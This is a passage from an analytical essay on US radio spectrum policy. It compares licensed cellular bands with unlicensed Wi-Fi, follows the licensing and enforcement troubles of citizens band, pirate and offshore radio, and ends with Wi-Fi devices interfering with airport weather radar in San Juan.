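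The FCC tested this on cellular licenses that had changed hands. In New York and Los Angeles, one of the two licenses was sold in 1990, and from 1991 to 1994 the buyer charged no more than the rival that had received its license free. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because two companies competing for the same customers would probably charge similar prices anyway. Kwerel and Strack also concede that a bidder who pays too much may go bankrupt, and that construction can stop while creditors argue over the license.

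Another worry was that auctions would shut out small companies. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* says that, by the FCC's count, 484 of the first 608 winners were "designated entities", a category that includes small businesses, rural phone companies and firms owned by women or minorities. The count does not show how much spectrum each winner got, or how many later sold it to a large carrier.

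### What exclusive control contributed

The evidence on exclusivity itself is more favorable. A carrier that splits its cells pays for the new towers but keeps all the extra capacity. If it shared the band with other users, their traffic could use up the capacity it had paid for.

Business radio offers a rough comparison. Before cellular service, taxi companies and other private users in large cities had to share channels extensively, and Davis describes frequent interference and poor service. Kwerel and Williams also found that too many radios crowded the shared channels. They write that operators with exclusive channels chose to install equipment that used less spectrum, but they give no figures, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

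Exclusive licensing also limited competition at first, since each city had only two cellular carriers. By the late 1990s, after the FCC had licensed more spectrum for mobile phones, over three-quarters of the US population lived in markets with at least five competitors. Auctions sped this up, but the FCC also had to release more frequencies and divide them among more companies.

Under the older rules, a television station could not use its channel for phone calls, even if doing so caused no interference. Kwerel and Williams estimated that letting a single UHF station in Los Angeles switch to cellular service could produce a net gain of more than $1 billion. Flexible-use licenses let carriers change how they used their frequencies without asking the FCC to rewrite its rules. They could replace their first analog networks with digital ones and later use the same frequencies mostly for data.

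Flexibility should also help spectrum reach new owners. Coase's argument for property rights implies that a company with idle frequencies will sell or lease them to one that needs them. Benkler examined whether such deals happened after the iPhone overloaded AT&T's network. Clearwire controlled about 150 megahertz in most major markets and, by one estimate, was using about a tenth of it. AT&T and Clearwire made no deal. Clearwire's frequencies were higher than AT&T's and came in one continuous block, while AT&T had built its network around separate channels for sending and receiving. AT&T did agree to buy other frequencies from Qualcomm for $1.93 billion, but regulators took about a year to approve the purchase.

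Small trades were also rare. An online spectrum exchange that opened in 2008 had arranged only $8 million in sales by the following August. In 2010, its chief technology officer gave a talk titled "Why Haven't Secondary Markets Been Successful?"

The economists John Mayo and Scott Wallsten see a healthier market. They counted transfers of about 10 billion "megahertz-pops" a year from 2003, where one megahertz-pop is one megahertz of spectrum covering one person. For a population of 300 million, that is a large amount, equivalent to about 33 megahertz of nationwide spectrum each year. Benkler objects that this does not measure how much communication the transferred frequencies carry. It also does not measure how many of the buyers were newcomers with a new kind of service. Licenses do change hands, but there is little sign of the quick, small trades that would let an inventor rent part of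 a carrier's band.

### The 1985 rule

In May 1985, the FCC opened several bands to unlicensed spread-spectrum devices, a decision that drew little attention. Its main champion was Michael Marcus, an FCC engineer. In *Wi-Fi and Bluetooth*, a first-person account, Marcus (2009) writes that the rule began as part of a program to remove outdated technical restrictions, rather than as an attempt to bring particular products to market. The program started under President Carter and continued under President Reagan.

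Marcus's slides for IEEE 802, the engineering committee behind the Wi-Fi standard, trace the idea to a 1980 report by the research organization MITRE on civilian uses of spread spectrum, which was then mostly a military technology. The FCC opened a proceeding in 1981. Hewlett-Packard supported the plan, but most of the industry opposed it. According to Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History*, cordless phone manufacturers feared that the FCC would adopt the plan and ignore their own request for more frequencies. Lucasfilm, which had been having trouble transmitting the voice of the robot C-3PO, was one of the few supporters.

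The choice of bands made the rule politically possible. Existing users objected to sharing almost everywhere else, so the FCC turned to the bands it had set aside for industrial, scientific and medical (ISM) equipment, which uses radio energy for purposes such as heating. Microwave ovens leak some of that energy around 2.4 gigahertz, so most communications companies had little interest in those frequencies. The order opened 234.5 megahertz in three bands, according to High Tech Forum's *Some history on unlicensed spectrum*.

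The FCC let a device transmit at up to one watt for almost any purpose, but required it to use one of two spread-spectrum methods. One is frequency hopping, in which the device jumps rapidly from channel to channel. The other combines the data with a fast code that spreads the signal across a wide band, and a receiver that knows the code can recover the data.

The FCC relaxed these requirements slowly. In June 1990, it announced more freedom in designing such devices (FCC, 1990). But it later refused a request to let frequency-hopping devices in the two upper bands use as few as 20 channels, and kept the minimum at 75. The basic rules of 1985 lasted until 2002.

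The legal scholar John Blevins credits Wi-Fi to regulation rather than luck. *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes his argument that the FCC resisted strong industry opposition and then spent decades improving the rules. He is right that the band needed a regulator willing to allow unlicensed use. But the FCC did not foresee home wireless networks, and its rules worked partly because they did not require it to predict how the band would be used.

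### From the rule to Wi-Fi

Twelve years passed before engineers agreed on the first Wi-Fi standard, 802.11, in 1997. Products followed in 1998, with a top speed of 2 million bits per second. A version that ran at up to 11 million bits per second reached stores in early 2000.

The wait for wireless networks after 1985 was as long as the one between AT&T's cellular proposal and the first service in Chicago, but the harm was different. AT&T had a design in 1971 and needed the government's consent to sell it. Makers of wireless networks already had permission after 1985 but still had to develop cheap equipment and settle on a standard. Meanwhile, companies could sell other products in the same bands.

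In 2000 companies backing HomeRF, a rival to Wi-Fi, asked the FCC to change the rules at 2.4 gigahertz, and Wi-Fi's supporters objected. Hazlett called the dispute a "mess" caused by scarcity. But Wi-Fi became the common standard, and the crowding he predicted did not stop its growth.

By 2012 the newest Wi-Fi equipment had a theoretical top speed of 1.3 billion bits per second, about 650 times that of the first products. Actual speeds were much lower. One reviewer measured 331 million bits per second at 15 feet and 208 million at 100 feet. Both were still far above the average speeds of 3 to 14 million that another reviewer measured on 4G phone networks, although 4G signals covered much greater distances. The record supports Werbach's argument that manufacturers in a shared band will keep improving their radios, though it does not show that they can do so indefinitely in a crowded apartment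 building.

Technical rules still made a difference. In the 5 gigahertz range, the FCC opened three separate pieces of spectrum with different technical requirements, and manufacturers found it hard to build a device that could use all of them. The FCC simplified the requirements in 2014 and kept this experience in mind when it later opened the 6 gigahertz band.

The phone companies themselves became major users of Wi-Fi. When iPhone owners overloaded AT&T's network, the company moved traffic to its own public hotspots, which numbered almost 30,000 by the end of 2011. Customers' home and office routers carried even more of the traffic. In France, the mobile operator SFR let its phone customers connect through the home routers of its broadband subscribers.

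### Benkler's survey of seven markets

In 2012 Benkler compared how much seven wireless markets relied on licensed and open bands. He gathered estimates from market research firms and company documents, then sorted the products by the kind of spectrum they used. The Ford Foundation and the Harvard Law School Library helped pay for the data, rather than companies with a stake in the result. But Benkler had argued for open wireless since the 1990s, and he sorted some of the products himself.

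| Market | Open wireless | Licensed spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | 40–70% of traffic | The rest |
| Healthcare | About 80% of the wireless market | 17%, mostly phones |
| Smart-grid communications | About 70% of the US market | One supplier with its own frequencies (20%) and a little cellular |
| Inventory tracking | Most radio tags | Tracking of express packages |
| Access control | Most key cards and door readers | Remote unlocking of cars |
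| Mobile payments | Early toll tags and contactless cards | No clear advantage |
| Fleet management | The system used by the delivery company UPS | Most of the market |

Fleet management stayed with licensed networks because a moving truck can be anywhere in the country, and its owner may want to reach it at any moment. UPS instead had its trucks store data during the day and send it over an unlicensed link when they returned to the garage. In healthcare, Wi-Fi works for patients in hospital beds because they are always near a router, but a heart patient who is out walking needs a cellular connection in an emergency.

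The percentages measure different things, and the choice of measure can change the comparison. One research firm expected cellular devices to make up 2.5 percent of the remote patient monitors shipped in 2016 but 44 percent of the revenue in North America. comScore estimated that just over 40 percent of mobile data went over Wi-Fi in December 2011. The share was 75 percent for Apple's devices and only 29 percent for Android devices, so the total depended heavily on which phones people bought.

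Benkler's category of open wireless also includes bands that are not open to everyone. Philips and GE Healthcare had about two-thirds of the North American market for patient monitoring in 2008, and both sold equipment for frequencies the FCC had reserved for medical devices. Hospitals must register to use those frequencies but get no exclusive right to them. Philips recommended the reserved band for life-critical data and described the Wi-Fi bands as a space for devices of all kinds. This qualifies Benkler's answer to Hazlett's example of the brain surgeon, because some of the hospitals' most urgent signals traveled in a band closed to other users.

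Wi-Fi usually covers only the last few meters of a connection, and a cable or phone line carries the data the rest of the way. In a 2011 study, the equipment maker Cisco found that people used only 35 percent of their mobile data on the move. They used the rest at home (40 percent) and at work (25 percent), where a wired connection was usually close by. Some companies that relied mainly on Wi-Fi still needed a licensed network as a backup. Republic Wireless, for example, sold a $19 monthly plan whose phones used Wi-Fi when it was available and Sprint's cellular network otherwise.

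All these shares date from 2008 to 2012, before 5G, so they are historical rather than current. They show that open bands were by then carrying important commercial and medical traffic, which many earlier critics had thought impossible.

### Smart meters in the United States and Europe

Benkler used smart electricity meters to make a rough comparison of American and European spectrum rules. A smart meter reports a household's electricity use to the power company by radio or through the power line. In the first quarter of 2012, 87 percent of the communication units shipped for these meters in the United States were wireless, 75 percent formed unlicensed mesh networks, in which meters relay each other's messages, and 1 percent were cellular. In Europe, about 15 percent were wireless, and all the wireless units a year earlier had been cellular.

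The United States had a continuous block of 26 megahertz around 900 megahertz that any unlicensed device could use. Europe offered 3 megahertz for general use at comparable frequencies, split into two pieces and with much lower power limits. Europe also had stricter limits at 2.4 gigahertz.

Europe's power grid is different too. Each transformer serves more homes, which makes it cheaper to send data through the power lines. That could explain why European companies used so little radio, but not why the radio systems they did buy were cellular. Landis+Gyr, a large manufacturer, and Trilliant both sold mesh networks in North America and cellular ones in Europe. The rules are a likely reason for that difference, and a Trilliant executive gave the same explanation.

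The case therefore shows that a large unlicensed band can encourage a technology that a small one discourages. It is weaker evidence about licensing itself, because European utilities could have bought cellular service but mostly preferred to communicate over power lines.

### What each kind of spectrum is worth

Economists have tried to settle the argument by putting a dollar value on each system. Hazlett and Leo counted about $225 billion in worldwide equipment sales in 2006 for networks with flexible licenses, including handsets, and $3.8 billion for unlicensed local networks.

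Benkler replied that sales are a poor guide to usefulness when one product delivers a similar service at a much lower price. In 2006 US newspapers earned $4.75 billion from classified advertisements, about 190 times the revenue of Craigslist, a website that was taking over the same business. That difference in revenue did not mean that a newspaper advertisement was 190 times as useful.

Other studies estimated what Wi-Fi was worth to its users:

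- A study paid for by Microsoft put the value of Wi-Fi in homes at $4.3 billion to $12.6 billion a year.
- A study commissioned by Google arrived at about $12 billion a year from the value of faster connections, or $25 billion from Wi-Fi's share of phone traffic.
- Mark Cooper of the Consumer Federation of America estimated about $50 billion a year, counting both the benefit to users and the money phone companies saved.

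Microsoft and Google both gain when people can get online cheaply, so they had an interest in a high estimate of Wi-Fi's value. The estimate also depends on the method, which is a bigger problem. Google's study produced an estimate twice as high when it valued Wi-Fi by its share of traffic. That method gives data the same value whether it carries a video watched at home or a call for help from the roadside, but Benkler admits that data sent on the move may be worth more.

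Hausman estimated that consumers gained about $50 billion a year from cellular service in the 1990s. This matches Cooper's figure for Wi-Fi, but the two are not comparable because they cover different years and kinds of benefit and assume different alternatives. People could still plug in a cable if they had no Wi-Fi, but they had little to replace a mobile phone with.

A regulator also has the narrower task of deciding what to do with the next band, and the total value of everything already built is a poor guide to that. An extra 20 megahertz may be worth a great deal to a carrier that has run out of capacity, or to inventors who have no band with the range they need.

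### One band under both rules

Neither success shows what the opposite rule would have produced in the same frequencies. In 1985 a license for a band already used by microwave ovens would probably have attracted few bidders, so we do not know what a private owner would have built there. We also do not know how unlicensed devices would have performed in the cellular bands. Benkler points out that limits on unlicensed power mainly protect licensed neighbors. Unlicensed devices may therefore have done poorly over long distances because the rules kept them short-range. But if strangers could all transmit at high power, each would interfere with others over a much larger area.

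The FCC came closest to a direct comparison of licensed and unlicensed use in the 1990s, when it was clearing frequencies near 1900 megahertz for personal communications services, or PCS. It assigned most of the band to exclusive licensees and reserved 20 megahertz in the middle for unlicensed devices, plus another 10 megahertz near 2.4 gigahertz. Utilities, local governments and others already had microwave links in the PCS band, and newcomers generally had to pay to move those links.

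An exclusive licensee had good reason to pay existing users to move, because it knew which links it needed to clear and it alone would use the frequencies afterward. Under the plan the FCC adopted in 1992, the licensee could negotiate with most of them for two years and then make them leave if it covered their costs, though public safety agencies could stay.

Makers of unlicensed devices were in a much worse position. A customer might carry a portable device anywhere, so the band had to be clear across the whole country before anyone could sell one. The FCC created an organization called UTAM to collect fees from manufacturers and pay for the moves. The band could not be ready without this money, but companies did not want to contribute before they knew when they could use it.

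Cordless phones eventually used the upper 10 megahertz. The FCC approved no devices for 1915 to 1920 megahertz, and in 2004 it reassigned those frequencies to licensed services. By then Wi-Fi, operating in other bands, had met the demand for portable wireless data.

This is a real failure of open access, though the version that failed was badly designed. The FCC had split the unlicensed frequencies into small pieces, reserved some for voice and others for data, and required devices to follow a particular protocol. Benkler thinks the fragmentation and the clearing costs would have been enough to make it fail. He suggests that the government clear a band first and recover the cost later through a fee on each device.

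The ISM bands had needed no such payment, because new devices could work around the microwave ovens. This largely explains why Wi-Fi succeeded and unlicensed PCS did not. In radio, an exclusive license is most useful when one company has to build a network across a whole region or buy out existing users. Open access has worked best over short distances, in bands that were ready to use and had simple rules, where many companies could try ideas that the FCC had not thought of.

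## Citizens band, pirate and offshore radio: licenses that people ignored

Companies spent years fighting over cellular licenses because they were so valuable. A citizens band license cost a few dollars but gave its holder very little, and in the 1970s many Americans did not bother to get one. Pirate broadcasters also went on the air without permission, and other stations avoided the rules by transmitting from Mexico or from ships at sea.

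### How citizens band worked

Citizens band (CB) radio lets people talk over short distances on shared channels. It is unrelated to CBRS, the newer shared band around 3.5 gigahertz. The FCC created a citizens radio service in 1945, but its frequencies required expensive equipment, and by 1958 the agency had issued only 40,000 licenses. That year it opened 23 channels near 27 megahertz, where sets cost less.

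Applicants for a CB license took no test, did not have to show that they needed a radio, and got no channel of their own. The license mainly served to identify people. The FCC gave each licensee a call sign, which the operator had to announce at the start and end of every transmission. The Associated Press' *CB Radio Guide* (1977) told new owners that officials could use the call sign to trace anyone who misused the airwaves.

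The FCC also regulated what people said. It intended CB for business and necessary personal messages, and in 1965 it tightened its rules against idle talk. Two stations could talk for no more than five minutes and then had to stay silent for five. Hobbyists had ignored such limits from early on. In the early 1960s, when CB had about 350,000 licensees, Time described channels choked with chatter day and night.

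CB became a national craze after the oil embargo of 1973–74, when the government lowered the highway speed limit to 55 miles per hour. Truckers used their radios to warn each other about speed traps, and songs and films made the habit fashionable. According to the Associated Press, annual sales first passed one million sets in 1973 and reached 10 million in 1976.

### The flood of applications

Early in 1975 the FCC cut the price of a five-year license from $20 to $4. It received 32,000 applications in January 1974, 73,000 in January 1975 and 513,000 in January 1976, according to Bradley (1976) in *Citizens Band Radio Digest*. Applications more than doubled between February and March 1975, which suggests that the lower fee attracted applicants. But they had also more than doubled over the previous year, so the fee cut explains only part of the growth.

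An FCC official said in 1975 that an examiner could spend only about two minutes on each application. Quello (1976) wrote in *CB Radio*, an article for the Detroit News, that about 600,000 applications arrived each month. At two minutes each, they would keep about 125 people busy full time, with little time to do more than check that each form was complete. In June 1977 the FCC put the rate at one million a month in a request to dispose of old paperwork (FCC, 1977).

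Quello acknowledged that long waits for a license had often led people to transmit illegally. The FCC responded with a temporary permit that let buyers start transmitting as soon as they mailed the application, without waiting for anyone at the agency to read it.

The FCC soon stopped charging the fee. Walker, in *Rebel Convoys*, writes that the overwhelmed agency gave up on it, while the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Citizens Band Radio* attributes the change to a federal court decision. The court decision is the better explanation, because at the start of 1977 the FCC stopped collecting fees for all its licenses, including those for services that weren't flooded with applicants.

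### What the 1975 audit found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined CB as the boom accelerated. Its report *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) counted 1.5 million licenses in June 1975, up from 1.1 million six months earlier. These licenses covered almost 6 million transmitters, because one licensee could operate several.

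The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB violations in the 1975 fiscal year, 55 percent of all its complaints about radio interference. Neighbors heard CB voices during their television programs. Some users had bought amplifiers, available for less than $85, that raised a set's power to about ten times the legal limit. Others transmitted on frequencies assigned to government agencies and other radio services.

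GAO also surveyed businesses whose CB licenses were about to expire. Of those that answered, 62 percent completed half or fewer of their calls on the first try. Nearly a third did not plan to renew, most commonly because of idle chatter. Only 339 businesses gave usable answers, and those annoyed by the service may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey supports Hazlett's warning about congestion.

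The FCC had concluded that it needed 13 traveling teams to enforce the rules, but it had money for only four. Each team spent several evenings in a city tracking violators with direction-finding equipment, and GAO's auditors saw a team take as long as an hour to find one person. The teams' visits did not permanently reduce violations. The most common offense was failing to give a call sign, which made all the others harder to trace.

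Fines were small and often went unpaid. From 1972 to 1974 the FCC assessed 2,272 fines worth $488,000 and collected 1,377 payments totaling about $106,000. Part of the gap arose because the agency routinely reduced a $100 fine to $25. When people refused to pay, the FCC could refer them to the Justice Department, but it generally did not, because federal prosecutors had little interest in collecting such small sums.

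The law also put licensed operators at greater risk of punishment than unlicensed ones for the same offense. The FCC could fine a licensed operator but not an unlicensed one, who usually received a warning letter. Criminal prosecution was possible, but the FCC considered it too severe for most cases.

The Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020) summarizes a memo in which Justice Department lawyers called the CB rules "virtually unenforceable" because sets were easy to buy and violations were commonplace.

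### How many people had no license

GAO found no reliable count of unlicensed users, and the published estimates describe different groups. The FCC thought about a third of serious violators had no license. Other estimates, which GAO collected but did not attribute, ranged from 50 to 80 percent of all violators. When the FCC inspected trucks with CB radios, it found nearly 57 percent of the operators were unlicensed. Walker, writing decades later, says at least half of all CB users had no license at the height of the boom.

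Only Walker's figure covers CB users in general. The truck inspections are the strongest evidence because they were direct checks, but truckers who used CB to avoid the police had an unusually strong reason to stay anonymous. Sales figures don't show how many users were unlicensed either, because one license covered a whole family and several radios. Unlicensed use was clearly too common for the FCC to treat as an exception, whichever estimate is closest.

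### Permission by rule

The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982*, enacted in September, allowed the FCC to authorize CB stations by a general rule, without individual licenses, as long as operators obeyed the FCC's other rules. It also let the agency recruit CB users as unpaid monitors, who could report violations but not punish them.

The Act also gave the FCC the power to set minimum standards for how well televisions and other home electronics resist unwanted signals. Congress thus accepted that poor television sets, as well as illegal transmitters, caused some of the trouble between CB users and their neighbors.

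The FCC ended individual CB licenses in mid-1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio*, published that May, says the change would save more than $360,000 a year. The FCC conceded that the license had been worth little compared with what it cost to issue.

The FCC still requires a certified transmitter, prohibits amplifiers and limits antenna height, according to its page on citizens band radio. Anyone who follows these rules is automatically allowed to transmit, much like the owner of a Wi-Fi router.

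A CB operator named John Hays used an amplifier that raised his power to 750 watts, when the limit for an ordinary CB set is four. In open space, the extra power would carry a signal almost 14 times as far. He destroyed the amplifier after a visit from the FCC but was using another a few months later, at 75 watts. The agency fined him $15,000 for operating without a license, on the theory that the general permission to use CB covers only radios that meet the technical rules. It has used similar reasoning against operators of altered Wi-Fi equipment.

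CommLawBlog, a site written by communications lawyers, calls this unfair because the FCC would never have given Hays a license for such a transmitter. It says the agency should have fined him for excessive power or unauthorized equipment. The site objects to the legal label and the size of the fine. Nobody disputes that the FCC could still punish an individual for drowning out his neighbors after it had stopped trying to license everyone.

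### What happened to the band

The worst of the interference had passed by 1983, but the end of licensing cannot explain the improvement. The number of licensees had already fallen from about 14 million in 1979 to between 5 and 8 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Violations fell as casual users lost interest. The FCC had also disbanded its special enforcement groups, partly because of budget cuts.

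Crowding probably drove many of those users away, even though the FCC had expanded the band from 23 to 40 channels in 1977. Reason describes how informal pressure to behave well weakened as more conversations overlapped, until the band was a "virtual ghost town" by the early 1980s. Solar activity, which peaked around 1979, may have made the crowding worse. When it is high, the upper atmosphere reflects signals near 27 megahertz back to earth, so users hear stations hundreds of miles away on top of local ones.

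CB remained useful to people with a particular need for it. By 1983, Nebraska's program for reporting drunk drivers had received 3,660 calls in about two years, which led to 1,797 arrests. A state police officer said that a very large share of the calls came over CB. The Christian Science Monitor's *Breaker, Breaker* reported that sales rose again in the 1990s because CB was cheaper than a cell phone.

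CB therefore gives little support to either licensing or an open band. The license failed to limit entry or prevent abuse. But the band also became badly overcrowded, because access was inexpensive, channels were few, and radios could not automatically find a clear one. Wi-Fi later avoided much of this trouble by using low power and radios that wait for a gap before they transmit.

### Finding a pirate station

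Pirate broadcasters transmit on or next to the AM and FM bands without a license. There are far fewer of them than there were CB users, and they are easier to find because an FM station usually broadcasts for hours from a fixed antenna.

To find an unlicensed transmitter, FCC agents use a receiver with an antenna that is more sensitive in some directions than others. This gives them a bearing, which they can draw as a line on a map. They take a second bearing from another spot, and the transmitter should be close to where the two lines cross. A two-degree error puts the line about 350 meters off if the transmitter is 10 kilometers away, but only about 17 meters off if it is 500 meters away. The agents therefore start with rough bearings, then drive closer and measure again until they have identified the building. They also take several readings because signals that bounce off tall buildings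 can give false bearings.

Once the FCC knows a pirate station's address, it still has to make the station stop broadcasting. Congress tried to help with the PIRATE Act of January 2020, which raised the maximum fine to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, adjusted for inflation. The Act also required yearly sweeps of the five markets with the most pirates and let the FCC act against landlords who knowingly allow a pirate station on their property.

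In its *PIRATE Act Report to Congress* (2022), the FCC estimated that carrying out the Act would cost $11 million and complained that it had received no money to do so. The sweeps began only in late 2022. The FCC later hired six people and bought six direction-finding vehicles.

### Fines imposed and fines collected

A pirate case usually moves from a warning to a proposed fine and then to a forfeiture order, which confirms the amount. Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year* reports about $14.5 million in proposed fines and $5.5 million in confirmed ones from January 2021 to December 2024. The FCC had not reported whether it had collected any of the money.

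The FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists six forfeiture orders for the 2025 fiscal year, totaling about $3.55 million. Most of that was a $2.39 million fine against Fabrice Polynice, whose North Miami station had operated since at least 2012. He had told the FCC he could not afford to pay. Three other operators settled that year for a total of $26,000. They also agreed to stay off the air for twenty years and to pay much more if they broke the agreement.

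The settlements are small, but they may bring in more money than the large fines the FCC announces. Radio World's *FCC Updates Congress on Pirate Enforcement* notes that the agency has not said it collected any pirate fines outside these settlements. The FCC has also refused to say whether particular fines were paid, so it may have collected more than the public record suggests.

A single penalty may do little to stop a pirate station. One of the operators of Radio Impacto 2 in New York received a $20,000 fine in 2015 and never paid, according to Radio World. Federal marshals seized the station's equipment the next year. In 2023 the FCC fined the operators $2.3 million for unlicensed broadcasting. Transmitters are cheap enough to replace, and the FCC told Congress that pirate stations often go silent for a while and then return.

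The FCC cannot collect a fine by itself. It has to ask the Justice Department to sue, and lawyers in the field told Radio World that the department has more urgent work. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure in a case about fines on mobile carriers. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court did so because nobody has to pay a forfeiture order until the government wins a trial, in which a jury may hear the facts afresh. Until then the fine earns no interest, and refusing to pay brings no penalty.

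The agency has continued to issue warnings and fines as before. That September it warned property owners in Cleveland, the Bronx and Brooklyn (Radio Ink, *FCC Pirate Radio Fines Face New Test After SCOTUS Ruling*, 2026). In October it confirmed three more fines of $20,000 each. In *FCC Affirms Fines For Pirate Radio Operations*, Jacobson (2026) asked what would happen if the operators ignored them.

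Landlords are a more promising target because they usually have more to lose than a tenant with a transmitter. The FCC sent them 45 notices in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 28 in 2025. The number may have fallen because there were fewer pirates or because the agency was looking less hard. The 2026 report mentions no fines against property owners, so the threat of fines remains largely untested.

### Stations across the border

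John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, became rich implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their virility, and he advertised the operation on his own radio station. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew his license. He returned to the air in 1931 with a Mexican license, broadcasting from Villa Acuña, across the river from Del Rio, Texas. His station eventually reached 500,000 watts, ten times the limit for ordinary American stations, and listeners could hear it across much of the United States.

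Mexico had little reason to stop him. The United States and Canada had divided the best AM channels between themselves and left none for Mexico, so Mexican officials saw no need to protect American stations from interference. Other broadcasters selling medical cures or fortune-telling also set up along the border.

Congress tried to cut the stations off from their American studios. Since the Communications Act of 1934, anyone who sends programs from the United States to a foreign station that broadcasts back into the country has needed a permit. This stopped Brinkley from speaking to his transmitter over a telephone line, but he and others could record their programs on discs and have someone carry them across the river.

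A treaty did more to reduce the interference. In 1937 the countries of the region agreed in Havana on a plan that gave Mexico its own clear channels, so Mexico stood to gain from an orderly band. The plan took effect in March 1941, and Mexican authorities closed Brinkley's station that year. Powerful border stations returned after the war and again found a large American audience, but they now used channels assigned to Mexico. The treaty did not give the United States control over what its citizens heard.

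### Britain's offshore stations

In the early 1960s the BBC had a monopoly on radio in Britain and played little pop music. Radio Caroline began broadcasting in March 1964 from a ship anchored off Essex, beyond the three-mile limit of British waters. Radio London followed in December, and both stations sold advertising. British officials knew where the ships were, but their licensing law did not apply to foreign vessels on the high seas. They had more success against stations on abandoned wartime forts in the Thames Estuary, because courts found that the forts stood in British waters.

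In January 1965, members of the Council of Europe agreed to target the stations' support on land by each making it an offense for people under their jurisdiction to supply the stations, work for them or advertise on them. Denmark and Sweden had passed similar laws in 1962. Britain's Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act took effect in August 1967.

Radio London closed hours before the law came into force. The BBC launched its pop service, Radio 1, about six weeks later, so the loss of legal advertising explains the closure better than competition from the BBC does. Radio 1 hired several of the offshore presenters and probably made it harder for new stations to win back the audience.

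Radio Caroline stayed on the air after the ban, using supplies from the Netherlands, which had not yet passed a similar law. But the ban made it hard to earn money, and in March 1968 a Dutch company towed away Caroline's two ships over unpaid bills. The station returned in the 1970s and broadcast intermittently for years, even after the Netherlands passed its own ban in 1974. The bans ended offshore radio as a large business, but a determined station that needed little income could still broadcast.

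### When a license requirement holds

The mobile carriers in the Supreme Court case paid fines of almost $200 million before challenging them, although they could have refused to pay and waited for a trial. They argued that no carrier wants to defy its main regulator. Carriers depend on the FCC for their licenses and have reputations to protect. A regulator can therefore control a few large companies with penalties that barely affect a pirate broadcaster, who has a cheap transmitter, no license to lose and perhaps few assets.

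People also need a reason to get a license. Cellular carriers wanted one because it kept rivals off their frequencies. A CB license gave its holder a call sign and a greater chance of a fine, and the radio worked just as well without a license. Once millions of people owned CB radios, the FCC could not make up for this weak incentive by catching violators one at a time.

Finding a transmitter helps only if the authorities can act against it. British officials could see the pirate ships, and the FCC knows the addresses of many pirate stations. The British law succeeded against Radio London by targeting the station's advertisers, who were on land and had businesses to protect. The same approach has less effect on a volunteer station that spends almost nothing, or on a border station that has another government's permission.

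Regulators can also target manufacturers, since one company may supply thousands of users. The FCC banned the sale and use of CB amplifiers in January 1975, which was more practical than looking for every overpowered set. But the ban could not remove the amplifiers people already owned, and Hays replaced his within months of destroying it.

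## Wi-Fi equipment, airport weather radar and rules on what devices may do

The FCC tried to control how people used CB radios when millions already owned them. For Wi-Fi equipment in part of the 5 gigahertz range, it set rules for the devices themselves. Each device had to detect radar and move to another frequency, and the agency tested for this before allowing the device on sale. Most devices caused no trouble, but some approved models failed to recognize real radar signals, and some operators turned the detection off.

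### Sharing a band with weather radar

The federal government runs many radars at frequencies just above 5 gigahertz. One type, the Terminal Doppler Weather Radar, warns major airports of wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can force a plane down during takeoff or landing. Wind shear contributed to at least 32 accidents and incidents between 1964 and 1986, in which more than 600 people died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the radar in 1993 and had it at 45 airports by 2010.

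These radars use frequencies between 5,600 and 5,650 megahertz. The FCC let unlicensed devices use a wider range that includes those frequencies, provided they avoid any nearby radar. The method, called dynamic frequency selection, relies on a radio path working about equally well in both directions, so a device that receives strong pulses from a radar could also send a strong signal back to it.

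The device has to follow these steps:

1. It chooses a channel and checks it for radar for 60 seconds without transmitting.
2. If it detects none, it starts transmitting, and other devices can join its network.
3. It keeps checking the channel for radar while the network is in use.
4. If it detects radar pulses above a set strength, it must leave the channel.
5. It must then stay off that channel for at least 30 minutes.

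A device that radiates 200 milliwatts or more must respond to radar pulses as weak as about 0.4 billionths of a watt, and a less powerful device must respond to pulses as weak as about 0.6 billionths.

This method lets people use the band wherever there is no radar, without a license or having to ask anyone which channels are free. But every device has to recognize radar by itself. The FCC completed the rules in March 2006, after government agencies and manufacturers had spent three years testing prototypes, and approved the first device that August.

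To be approved, a device had to detect simulated pulses from several kinds of radar. The test signal for the weather radar was a burst of 18 pulses, each 1 microsecond long, at intervals of 1,428 microseconds. A device passed if it detected the burst in at least 60 percent of trials.

### The interference in San Juan

In early 2009 the FAA learned of interference with its weather radars, including the one in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Such interference blacks out strips of the radar display, hiding the weather in those directions. The FAA asked the NTIA for help, and a team of engineers spent two weeks in San Juan that March.

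*Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010), the first of three NTIA reports on the problem, describes interference reaching the radar from ten directions. The engineers took parts of the receiver apart and measured the incoming signals at several points inside it. The interference came from unlicensed 5 gigahertz devices in nine directions and from a cruise ship in the other. Inside the receiver, the devices' signals were between 4 and about 300 times as strong as the receiver's own electronic noise.

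The devices stood on tall buildings and on towers in the hills. Many belonged to small companies that sell wireless internet access. The devices should have detected the radar easily, because its pulses reached them at more than 10,000 times the strength at which they were required to respond.

The team traced the interference in one direction to a single device. FAA staff and the local FCC agent found it operating 10 megahertz below the radar's frequency and contacted the company that ran it. The company shifted its frequency another 10 megahertz away, and the strips in that direction disappeared within minutes.

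The engineers then borrowed equipment from local internet providers and tested it. On a rooftop, a device from Manufacturer A (the NTIA reports identify manufacturers only by letter) completed its 60-second check without detecting the radar and started transmitting on the radar's frequency. It took three minutes to detect the radar in one trial and five in the next. When the engineers turned its antenna away from the radar, it transmitted for 15 minutes without detecting anything. Yet an apparently identical unit detected the FCC's test signal every time.

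Manufacturer B's device detected neither the real radar nor the test signal. It also had a setting that let the user turn detection off, which the rules prohibit. Its case lacked the identification label that approved equipment carries, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the device may never have been approved. When the NTIA later asked Manufacturer B for a device to test, the company refused.

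### Why approved devices missed the radar

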